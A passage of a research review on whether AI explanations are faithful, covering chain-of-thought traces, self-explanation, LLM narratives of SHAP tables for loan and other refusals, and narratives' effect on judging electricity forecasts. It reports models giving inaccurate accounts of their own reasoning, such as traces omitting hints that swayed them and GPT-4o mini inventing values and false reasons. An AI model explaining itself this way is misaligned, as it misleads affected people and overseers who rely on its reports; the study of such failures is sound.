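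Yanda Chen and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for 12 reasoning models, whose traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure, so the choice of hints and scoring must matter a great deal. A second way of scoring the same traces raised the average to 82.6%. Newer models may acknowledge hints more often, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

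*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and tests whether the hint turns up when a model generates more traces for the same question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the model gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it at least once in 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra traces made little difference with less conspicuous hints. The paper's argument is a fair objection to calling every omission a false account, but it doesn't help the applicant much. She would see one trace at most, and if it leaves out the manager's note, she will draw the wrong conclusion about why the bank refused her.

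For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. It need not list every internal operation, but avoiding false statements is not enough. Traces can fail this standard without any hint. In one of their examples, a model wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning a correction, so anyone following the written steps would have reached a different answer.

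Explanations requested after the answer can also be unreliable. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals found that it added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup, matching a number near 36 with one near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers but omits the lookup.

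Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a reason why a trace can help a model reach the right answer without explaining how it did so. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write down whatever they need to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the mental work. Similarly, a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, may need the values 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to calculate the next one, 42, but those values don't give the formula.

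Traces can still be useful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may depend on its written steps when a problem is difficult, which makes the steps more likely to reveal something about the answer. They object to treating a trace as sufficient evidence on its own. They classified 1,000 papers on such traces with the help of GPT-4o and found that 21.7% relied on traces being faithful to the model's computation for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

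### Do models explain themselves better than other models do?

An explanation that leaves things out may still be better than anyone else's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other language models then predict what it will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

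$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raised correct predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less than a model's own explanations, even when the other models were stronger.

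In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted its stated principle.

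Mayne and colleagues studied models that had no special training in explaining themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provided that training in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They kept a target model fixed, trained other models, including a copy of the target, to answer questions about it, and compared the results directly. In one task, the target answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, and the explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers found the correct response by running the target again without the hint.

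When the target was Qwen3-8B, its trained copy got the whole response right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size with the same training, and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. In a second task, the researchers replaced part of the target's internal activity and had the explainers predict what would happen to its output. The copy scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. So the models explained themselves better than other models did, but only after training.

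The advantage may come from the explainer's similarity to the target, though, rather than from inspecting what the target did. In a third task, explainers described what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity represent, and a language model graded the descriptions. Llama's own copy scored 76.2 out of 100, but its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. A much larger relative with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled the target's. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen could also do well by answering the question itself without the hint, since the target would probably give the same answer.

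*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reviewing earlier work on self-prediction. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned, but does not accept that these results show explicit awareness of how a model processes information.

The advantage is hard to find when models make broader predictions about their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of how they would behave in an evaluation with how they and other models then behaved. The predictions fitted a model's own behaviour with a score of +0.27 and other models' behaviour with +0.25. A model that predicts its own behaviour may therefore be reporting what language models generally do. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of particular answers, so this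 result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that models' self-knowledge doesn't extend far beyond such explanations.

A separate explainer could also be given access to the first model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that turn this activity into readable descriptions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30. Another model, asked to predict whether edits like this would change Gemma's behaviour, did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. Their descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

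Karvonen and colleagues also cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved self-explanation by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. The 83.4% for Qwen's copy comes from questions with planted hints, so its explanations may be much less accurate on other questions.

### What each arrangement can be faithful to

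A separate explainer can be faithful to the material it receives, and software can partly enforce this. In Kim and Lee's system, the material includes the solver's whole solution, but training enforces agreement only with the final answer. Software can also require an explainer that receives SHAP values or a rule engine's record to give only the reasons they contain. If the material omits a decisive factor, the explainer can name it only by guessing.

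A model explaining itself can sometimes name a factor that affected its answer, so its explanation can be partly faithful to the computation. But neither the model nor its reader can guarantee this for any one answer. If a bank used a language model to decide on loans, for example, it would have to delete a manager's note from a case and run the case again to find out whether the note affected the decision.

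Training a copy of the model as the explainer has some advantages of both arrangements. The original doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy, and the copy shares what the original has learned. The copy's explanations can be faithful to the results of the kinds of experiment its developers trained it on. Li and colleagues still advise checking them against real experiments when the stakes are high.

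## How often does the generated text misstate the result it describes?

Checking thousands of narratives against their attribution tables by hand would take too long, so in December 2024 *How good is my story?* proposed a way to automate the checking. Later studies, including He and Martens's, have used the same approach.

### Scoring a narrative

A second language model, the extractor, reads the finished narrative and a list of the predictive model's inputs, but not the attributions. For each input mentioned in the narrative, the extractor records how important the input is made out to be (its rank), whether it is described as raising or lowering the prediction (its sign), and any value stated for it. Ordinary code then compares these entries with the table.

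Suppose the bank's language model had written this:

> We are declining this application because the estimated risk of default is 38%, above our limit of 30%. The loan size of 30,000 raised the estimate most. A credit history of only three years and the applicant's income also raised it.

The extractor's entries, with the correct ones in brackets where they differ, would be:

| Input | Rank | Sign | Value |
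|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 1 (2) | + | 30,000 |
| Credit history | 2 (1) | + | 3 years (1 year) |
| Income | 3 | + (−) | none given |

Each kind of entry gets its own score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct entries}}{\text{inputs mentioned} - \text{entries not given}}$$

This narrative scores 2 out of 3 for signs and 1 out of 2 for values, since it gives no figure for income. It scores only 1 out of 3 for ranks. Naming loan size as the main reason also pushes credit history out of first place, so the formula counts one mistake twice. Rank scores therefore tend to make narratives look less accurate than they are.

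The applicant could catch only one of these errors herself. She knows her credit history is one year long, but without the table she can't know that her income helped her or that the loan size mattered less than her history.

The 2024 scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large each wrote narratives about 60 predictions, using four inputs in each. They got 96% to 100% of signs and values right, and 82% to 91% of ranks. The researchers also made mistakes when they wrote narratives by hand from the same tables, getting about 97% of signs, 93% to 95% of values and 94% to 97% of ranks right.

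### Scores for five models

In November 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* applied the method to decisions that went against someone. The researchers trained a random forest on each of four public datasets and sampled 100 unfavourable cases from each:

| Data | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| German loan applications from the 1970s | Bad credit risk | Credit refused |
| Survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia | Will leave the company | Promotion refused |
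| Portuguese secondary-school students | Will fail the final year | Remedial classes |
| US law students | Will fail the bar exam | Admission refused |

Only the credit refusals are a normal use of such a prediction. The researchers attached the other decisions to predictions hypothetically. Five language models then explained each decision in at most 250 words. Their prompt contained the person's details, typical values among people who got the favourable decision, the predicted probability, the threshold, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

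| Model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, loan data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

With three inputs per narrative, Claude's score works out to about one wrong sign in every 24 narratives, GPT-4.1's to one in every six, and GPT-4o mini's to nearly one per narrative. Errors in values were the least common, and every model got at least 90% of values right on every dataset. Most rank errors (82%) listed the correct three inputs in the wrong order.

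The models almost always stated the predicted probability correctly. The only errors came from Ministral 14B on the Saudi data, where it was right 90.5% of the time. Even narratives that scored badly on their reasons could open with the right percentage, so an applicant who confirms that the 38% in her letter matches the bank's records learns very little about whether the reasons below it are correct.

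These figures are lower than the 2024 ones, probably because the 2026 cases were harder and not because language models got worse. Every 2026 case asked for an explanation of bad news. The 2024 version of Mistral Large got at least 98% of signs right, and the newer version got 90% here. The scores also come from one prompt and one attempt per case, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models by then, so a bank would need to measure its own system on its own refusals.

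### How strengths become reasons for refusal

In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them, as the faulty loan narrative does with income. The researchers call such a statement a plausible falsehood. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, misrepresented between 51% and 59% of favourable inputs in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

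A sign score of 71% is worse than it sounds, because a program that ignored the table and called every input a reason for refusal would get all the unfavourable inputs right. On the favourable inputs, where the table adds information, the small models did no better than chance.

Some of these errors happen because the language model's prior expectations override the data. In the Saudi dataset, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every sampled case where it appeared among the top inputs. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that people with more experience are more stable and committed. In the loan data, three values that sound bad had counted in applicants' favour: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a "critical" credit history. These values account for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o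 mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. In one narrative, Claude told the applicant that his "critical" history had helped him and that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same one, a figure included in the prompt for all five models.

*How good is my story?* had already found this tendency by tampering with the tables. The researchers flipped every sign and inverted the order of importance before giving the tables to the language models. The models reported 15% to 31% of the signs in their original direction, compared with the at most about 4% expected if they had copied flipped signs as accurately as real ones. In the student data, they most often "corrected" the sign for past class failures, which the altered table showed as helping students to pass. The researchers hypothesise that a sufficiently odd table leads a model to produce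 plausible text rather than carry out the task it was set. Real tables can also contain odd-looking signs, as the loan data show.

Other errors happen because the language model has to justify a decision that nothing in its prompt supports. This is possible because SHAP values are added to a base value, which can already be above the bank's limit. If the limit were 0.10 instead of 0.30 and the base value were still 0.20, an applicant whose three inputs contributed −0.02, −0.02 and −0.01 would end up at 0.15. The bank would refuse her, and an accurate narrative would tell her that every input had helped, but not enough to bring her below the limit.

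In a third of the student cases, all three top inputs pushed towards passing. Explanations from Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes presented these strengths as risks, and described past "challenges" in the records of students who had never failed a class. The study's prompt template doesn't include the base value, so the models lacked information that might have explained the decision. The researchers had also set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% risk of failing to collect enough cases, which probably made cases with only favourable top inputs more common than they would be in practice.

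GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. For some Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies, it replaced the actual value for outside offers with the most common value among promoted employees. It then told them that they had few outside offers, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. The extractor counts this as a value error, but the model also used the false value to support a false reason.

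### Unequal errors for women and men

An error that depends on a particular input value mostly affects people who have that value. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important input right for 37% of women and 70% of men. In the loan data, it tended to name the checking account as the main factor whatever the table showed. The checking account was the main factor for 57% of men and 38% of women, so the model named the right factor for 90% of men and 65% of women.

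*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* repeated the test with altered labels to find out whether the language models were reacting to how people were labeled or to the rest of their data. When the researchers described younger Saudi employees as older and changed nothing else, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the sign of the top input barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Its accuracy was 67% for employees who really were older. The model's errors were about experience, which younger employees had less of.

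Hiding sex, age and health from the language model is therefore not a reliable remedy. In one case, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the values in Saudi women's narratives from 95.6% to 84.2%, because the model invented more values.

The study found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy, most of which disadvantaged women or younger employees. None occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, which made too few errors for large gaps to appear. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller gaps. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep applicants' data private, may give applicants less accurate reasons.

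Even Claude's narratives differed between groups in what they left out. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude told 38% of non-white law applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This was true, but saying it used up some of the 250 words, and narratives that included it mentioned fewer than half as many of the less important inputs as narratives without it.

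### Claims that go beyond the table

The three scores cover only part of what a narrative contains. In the student data, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and in 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. The scoring doesn't penalise this invented reason, because it checks signs and ranks only for the top three inputs. If the narrative correctly gives the student's health as "very bad", it earns a point for an accurate value.

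Other claims can't be checked against the prompt. For example, a narrative about the loan might include the justification that people with short credit histories haven't yet learned to manage debt, but the table doesn't show whether this is true.

Advice raises a similar problem. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* prints a narrative by Claude that scored 100% for values, signs and ranks. In it, Claude tells an applicant who asked for a 48-month loan that the most effective step would be to ask for one closer to 18 months. The advice may well be right, but readers can't confirm it from the SHAP values for a 48-month loan.

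*How good is my story?* tried to score these added claims, which it calls assumptions, by their perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives each token the probability $p_i$ in view of those before it,

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five.

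The measure failed in the most important case, when the language models wrote from tables with flipped signs. The perplexity of their assumptions did not rise consistently, and for two of the four models it fell, because the models made plausible assumptions to justify the nonsensical signs. This is a limit of the whole approach, since perplexity tracks how ordinary a sentence sounds. GPT-4o mini's remark about experience and stability sounds ordinary, but it was wrong about the prediction it was supposed to explain.

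### Mistakes by the extractor

The extractor is a language model too, so some of the errors it reports may be its own. It can also miss real errors, which matters most in systems that use an extractor to send faulty narratives back for correction before anyone sees them.

To check for missed errors, the 2024 researchers ran the extractor on 60 narratives generated from shuffled tables, and it flagged all 60. To check for false alarms, they ran it on their 60 handwritten narratives. It flagged eight, seven of which were wrong or ambiguous, leaving one false alarm among the 53 narratives they took to be correct.

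The shuffled-table test shows little about how often the extractor would miss a single wrong sign in an otherwise accurate narrative. A narrative from a shuffled table usually contains several errors, and the extractor needed to notice only one to flag it. Yet the researchers relied largely on this test when they assumed that the 52 handwritten narratives without a flag were correct.

The 2026 study used Grok 4.20 as its extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and xAI's models had written none of the narratives. The researchers checked 100 extractions against the narratives by hand and found 94 entirely correct. The other six included three wrong values and one wrong sign. The researchers also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between groups.

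One wrong sign in 100 narratives is negligible compared with GPT-4o mini's error rate. Three wrong values in 100 narratives is an error rate of roughly 1% of values, about the same as the best models' rate. The gap between 98.9% for Claude and 99.8% for GPT-4.1 may therefore not be meaningful.

### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

In the United States, a wrong reason in the loan letter could also break the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the rule as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a statement of reasons must give the principal ones, and failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. Language models nearly always report the 38% estimate and the 30% limit correctly,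 but those figures alone would not be enough. The bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. Giving the applicant's income as a reason would fail this test, because her income lowered the estimate.

The commentary requires less than a narrative provides. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. "Length of credit history" and "loan size" would be enough, and ordinary code could print both from the table. The lender may also choose the reasons by any method whose results are substantially similar to those of two methods the commentary describes. One of them compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. In a scorecard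 that simply adds up points for unrelated factors, SHAP values amount to the same comparison. But in the bank's model, a short history counts for more when the loan is large, so the bank would have to show that the results were substantially similar.

A recent revision of the rule did not change these requirements for refusal notices. The 2026 changes listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants, special credit programmes and small-business data. According to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026), the April amendments took effect on 21 July, and two organisations sued in October to overturn them. Lenders now have less guidance on applying the rule to complicated models because, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew its circular on refusal notices for decisions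 based on complex algorithms in May 2025.

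## How do errors pass from the result into the explanation?

A narrative can match its attribution table in every value, sign and rank and still describe a wrong prediction. An error in the prediction carries through the attribution table into the narrative, and the attribution method and the language model can each add more errors.

### Right and wrong results, faithful and unfaithful explanations

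Suppose that if the bank is wrong to refuse the applicant, it is because the clerk typed one year of credit history instead of eleven. Whether the refusal is right or wrong, the letter explaining it may or may not give the model's actual reasons.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | She would have defaulted, and the letter gives her short credit history as the main reason | She would have defaulted, but the letter gives her income as the main reason |
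| Wrong result | She would have repaid, and the letter gives the mistyped one-year history as the main reason | She would have repaid, and the letter gives her income as the main reason |

The applicant sees a percentage and a few fluent sentences whether or not the bank is right and whether or not the letter is faithful. But when the bank has the length of her credit history wrong, a faithful letter shows her the mistake. She knows her history is eleven years long and can ask the bank to correct its record. If the letter cites her income instead, she doesn't see the mistake and may send the bank her payslips.

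She can catch the mistake only because it concerns a fact she knows. If her history really were short and the model had learned to overrate the risk of short histories, she could not recognise anything in a faithful letter as false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong, an effect known as adversarial helpfulness.

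### How the errors multiply

Assume a system whose results are right 90% of the time. Its attributions are faithful to the predictive model 95% of the time, and its narratives are faithful to the attributions 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, an error in one part makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, and the chance that all three parts are right is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.7695$$

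The explanation as a whole is faithful when both the attribution and the narrative are, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. (This ignores the odd case in which a mistake in the narrative happens to cancel one in the attribution.)

| | Faithful explanation | Faulty explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 76.95% | 13.05% | 90% |
| Wrong result | 8.55% | 1.45% | 10% |
| Total | 85.5% | 14.5% | 100% |

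Nearly one case in four contains an error, although no single part fails more than one time in ten. The most common failure is a correct result with a faulty explanation (13%), followed by a wrong result with a faithful explanation (8.6%).

If errors in the result and the explanation are independent, a reader who checks an explanation against the model and finds it faithful also learns nothing about whether the result is right. One result in ten is wrong whether the explanation is faithful (8.55 of 85.5) or faulty (1.45 of 14.5).

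Making narratives more faithful doesn't stop errors in the result from passing into the explanation. A system built by He and Martens sends faulty narratives back for correction until a checker reports that "the narrative is 100% faithful to the SHAP table". If such a system made every narrative faithful, all three parts would be right in 85.5% of cases, but the share of wrong results with faithful explanations would also rise, from 8.6% to 9.5%.

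### Why errors cluster

Errors in results and explanations are often not independent, because the same cases cause trouble at several stages. Suppose one case in ten is unusual. In ordinary cases, results are right 95% of the time and explanations are faithful 90% of the time, but in unusual cases both figures fall to 45%. Overall, results are right 90% of the time and explanations are faithful 85.5% of the time. If errors are independent within each group, the result and the explanation are both wrong in about 3.5% of all cases, compared with 1.45% if errors were independent across all cases. In unusual cases, both are right only about a fifth of the time.

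A faulty explanation is now a sign that the result may also be wrong. About 24% of the results with faulty explanations are wrong, compared with under 8% of those with faithful ones. A bank could have a person review every case in which the checker finds a mistake in the explanation, instead of only correcting the text.

Predictive models tend to be less accurate on inputs unlike their training data, and attributions may be too. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) tested this with text classifiers. The researchers expected post-hoc explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar kinds of text, but scores on two standard measures of faithfulness rose misleadingly. They recommend comparing an explanation's score with the score for randomly chosen words. Without that comparison, a developer could conclude that explanations are most faithful on the kinds of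 text where they have become unreliable.

Other kinds of explanation besides narratives can also be worse for some groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examined explanations made by training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The simple model matched the complicated one better for some groups than for others, with differences of up to 7%. If the complicated model is also less accurate for a group with worse explanations, members of that group will get a disproportionate share of the cases where both the prediction and the explanation are wrong. The language model that writes a narrative also makes these errors more likely to occur together, because it tends to misreport attributions that contradict common sense, and a predictive model that has learned something false may produce such attributions.

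When a language model produces both the answer and the explanation, the two are unlikely to be independent. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words that language models cited in their explanations with the words that simple, transparent classifiers used as evidence. Explanations of correct predictions cited more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of incorrect predictions. The explanations of incorrect predictions may still have been faithful, since if a word misled the model, a faithful explanation would cite it.

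A second language model is not an independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors in rough numerical estimates correlated at about 0.65 on its more robust measures, though models from the same family were not detectably more alike. If the errors had been independent, pooling 15 models should have reduced the error by a factor of almost four, but in the main dataset pooling barely reduced it. Both studies tested answers to questions, not explanations, so the figures may not apply to a model that checks narratives.

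### A test on electricity forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives help a reader judge predictions. In an earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), language models graded narratives for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. The best writers averaged more than 4 out of 5, but nobody had tested whether their narratives improved decisions.

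The researchers used four years of electricity records from one household near Paris. They trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to forecast the next week's consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. They kept 60 weeks for testing and calculated SHAP values for each forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then each wrote a narrative of up to 200 words about every forecast.

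The same two language models also acted as judges. Their prompts described them as having a limited background in machine learning. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and depending on the test they also saw the SHAP values, the forecasting model's past accuracy and a narrative. They made 2,730 judgements across five tasks, rating their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
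|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far the forecast missed | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Study five earlier weeks, then estimate the miss for a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that narratives are useless, because the tests could easily have missed a real benefit. In the third task, for example, the results are compatible with anything from a one-fifth reduction in the odds of a correct answer to more than a doubling.

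Three of these tasks may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. Judges estimated the miss by choosing one of four bands, and the correct band was 5% to 15% for 29 of the 60 weeks. Always picking that band would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were in the first two tasks, with or without narratives. It would also have been more accurate than the judges in the fourth task.

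The slight drop in the first task came from replies that counted as wrong because the software couldn't extract a confidence rating from them. This happened with 38 of the 240 replies with narratives and 13 of the 120 without. Excluding these replies, accuracy was 46.5% with narratives and 46.7% without.

### Forecasts from altered inputs

For the fifth task, Lukassen and colleagues created out-of-distribution inputs by altering the consumption records. In the cold months, they replaced the previous week's consumption with about 51 kWh, a fifth below the lowest value in the data. In the warm months, they replaced it with about 328 kWh, a fifth above the highest. They altered the six weeks before that similarly, then recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values and had the language models write new narratives. The judges had to call each forecast reliable or unreliable, and "unreliable" was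 correct whenever the inputs had been altered.

The judges flagged 30% of the altered cases without narratives and 15% with them, a statistically significant fall. With narratives, they also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 1.7% of the ordinary weeks instead of 5%. In signal detection terms, the judges were about as able to tell good forecasts from bad with narratives as without them ($d'$ went from 1.12 to 1.09), but they were more inclined to call any forecast reliable ($c$ went from −1.08 to −1.58).

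The narratives made the judges more inclined to accept any forecast, but there is little sign that they made the judges worse at telling forecasts with altered inputs from those without. On these figures, narratives would increase the number of correct judgements if fewer than about 18% of weeks had altered inputs. That increase would not be worth having where missing a failure does much more harm than a false alarm, as it would in a hospital.

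Nearly all of the effect came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the altered cases without narratives and 29% with them. GPT-4o flagged 5% without narratives and 1% with them, so its rate had little room to fall.

### How a faithful account can make a wrong result look reasonable

Suppose the altered inputs show a January week that follows seven weeks of almost no electricity use. A model built from decision trees treats an input of 51 kWh much like the lowest values in its training data, so it gives a low but plausible-looking forecast. The SHAP values add up to this forecast as usual, and the table doesn't show that the training data contained no winter like this one. A language model could accurately write that very low recent consumption reduced the forecast.

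The narrative gives a good reason for the low forecast and accurately describes what the model did, so a reader who checks whether the reason makes sense will find that it does. To find the problem, the reader would have to ask whether a household near Paris could really have used so little electricity in December, and nothing in the narrative prompts that question. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that narratives make strange inputs seem reasonable in this way. They had thought a language model might use its general knowledge of seasons to point out the anomaly, but it evidently didn't do so well enough to help the judges.

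The experiment can't show that this happened, because the prompt asked the writer both to give reasons for the forecast and to tell the user how much confidence to place in it. For one ordinary week in November 2009, the model forecast 175.44 kWh. GPT-4o described the main contributions and advised, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a margin of 25 kWh either way. The household used 208.20 kWh, almost 33 more than the forecast.

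GPT-4o based the narratives' advice to trust the forecasts on the forecasting model's average accuracy over the test weeks. The prompt template gives the same accuracy figures for every case, although they don't apply to altered inputs. This advice may have made the judges more lenient. The researchers also state that the narratives faithfully described the altered cases, but they don't report scoring the narratives against the SHAP values.

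A faithful explanation can also expose a wrong result. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes an image classifier that mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Other explanation methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any picture of a bird. The paper's method produced "wetland habitat". Most heron pictures in the training data show wetlands, so the classifier had probably relied on the background. This mistake is easy to spot because a bird's surroundings don't determine its species, but the one in the electricity case is harder because low recent consumption is normally a sound basis for a low forecast.

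### Confidence and the placebo control

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that narratives inflate confidence, and that the presence of text causes this, whatever its content. Their results only partly support the first claim and do not show whether the second is true.

In the first task, the judges' average confidence was 3.33 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs. It rose to 3.81 when they also saw the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and to 3.92 when the researchers added a narrative that put those figures into prose. The second increase was not significant (p = .62), meaning that a difference at least this large would be common if narratives had no effect.

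The second task had a placebo control, in which judges saw a narrative written about a different week.

| | Average confidence | Compared with no narrative |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 3.81 | |
| Narrative about another week | 3.90 | p = .051 |
| Narrative about this week | 3.95 | p = .002 |

Real narratives raised confidence significantly, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the increase from placebo narratives fell just short of significance at the .05 level. The difference between real and placebo narratives was not significant (p = .12), but that doesn't show that their effects were equal. The effects also differed between judges. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with real narratives but only to 3.71 with placebos, which suggests that the narratives' content affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 4.00 with real narratives and rose to 4.09 with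 placebos.

These placebos also contained some relevant information. A narrative about another week still describes the same household and forecasting model, and may repeat the same accuracy figures and advice to trust the forecast. A stricter control would remove these details.

Narratives had no significant effect on confidence in the other three tasks. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On altered inputs, the judges' confidence averaged about 3.95 when they missed the problem and 3.5 when they caught it.

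### People and language-model judges

All of these judges were older language models. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that narratives would mislead people even more, but they didn't test this. They cite research in which language-model judges reached the same broad conclusions as people about explanations but were worse at checking numbers, which made up much of these tasks. One judge caught more than half of the altered cases and the other caught almost none, so we can't infer from these results how often a person would catch them.

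Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that accurate explanations can make people less likely to correct a wrong result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, a completely faithful explanation of those predictions. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

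The researchers thought the extra detail had distracted people from the strange layout. In a later experiment, they added a note that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The formula was still just as visible, so seeing it did not by itself prevent people from correcting the model.

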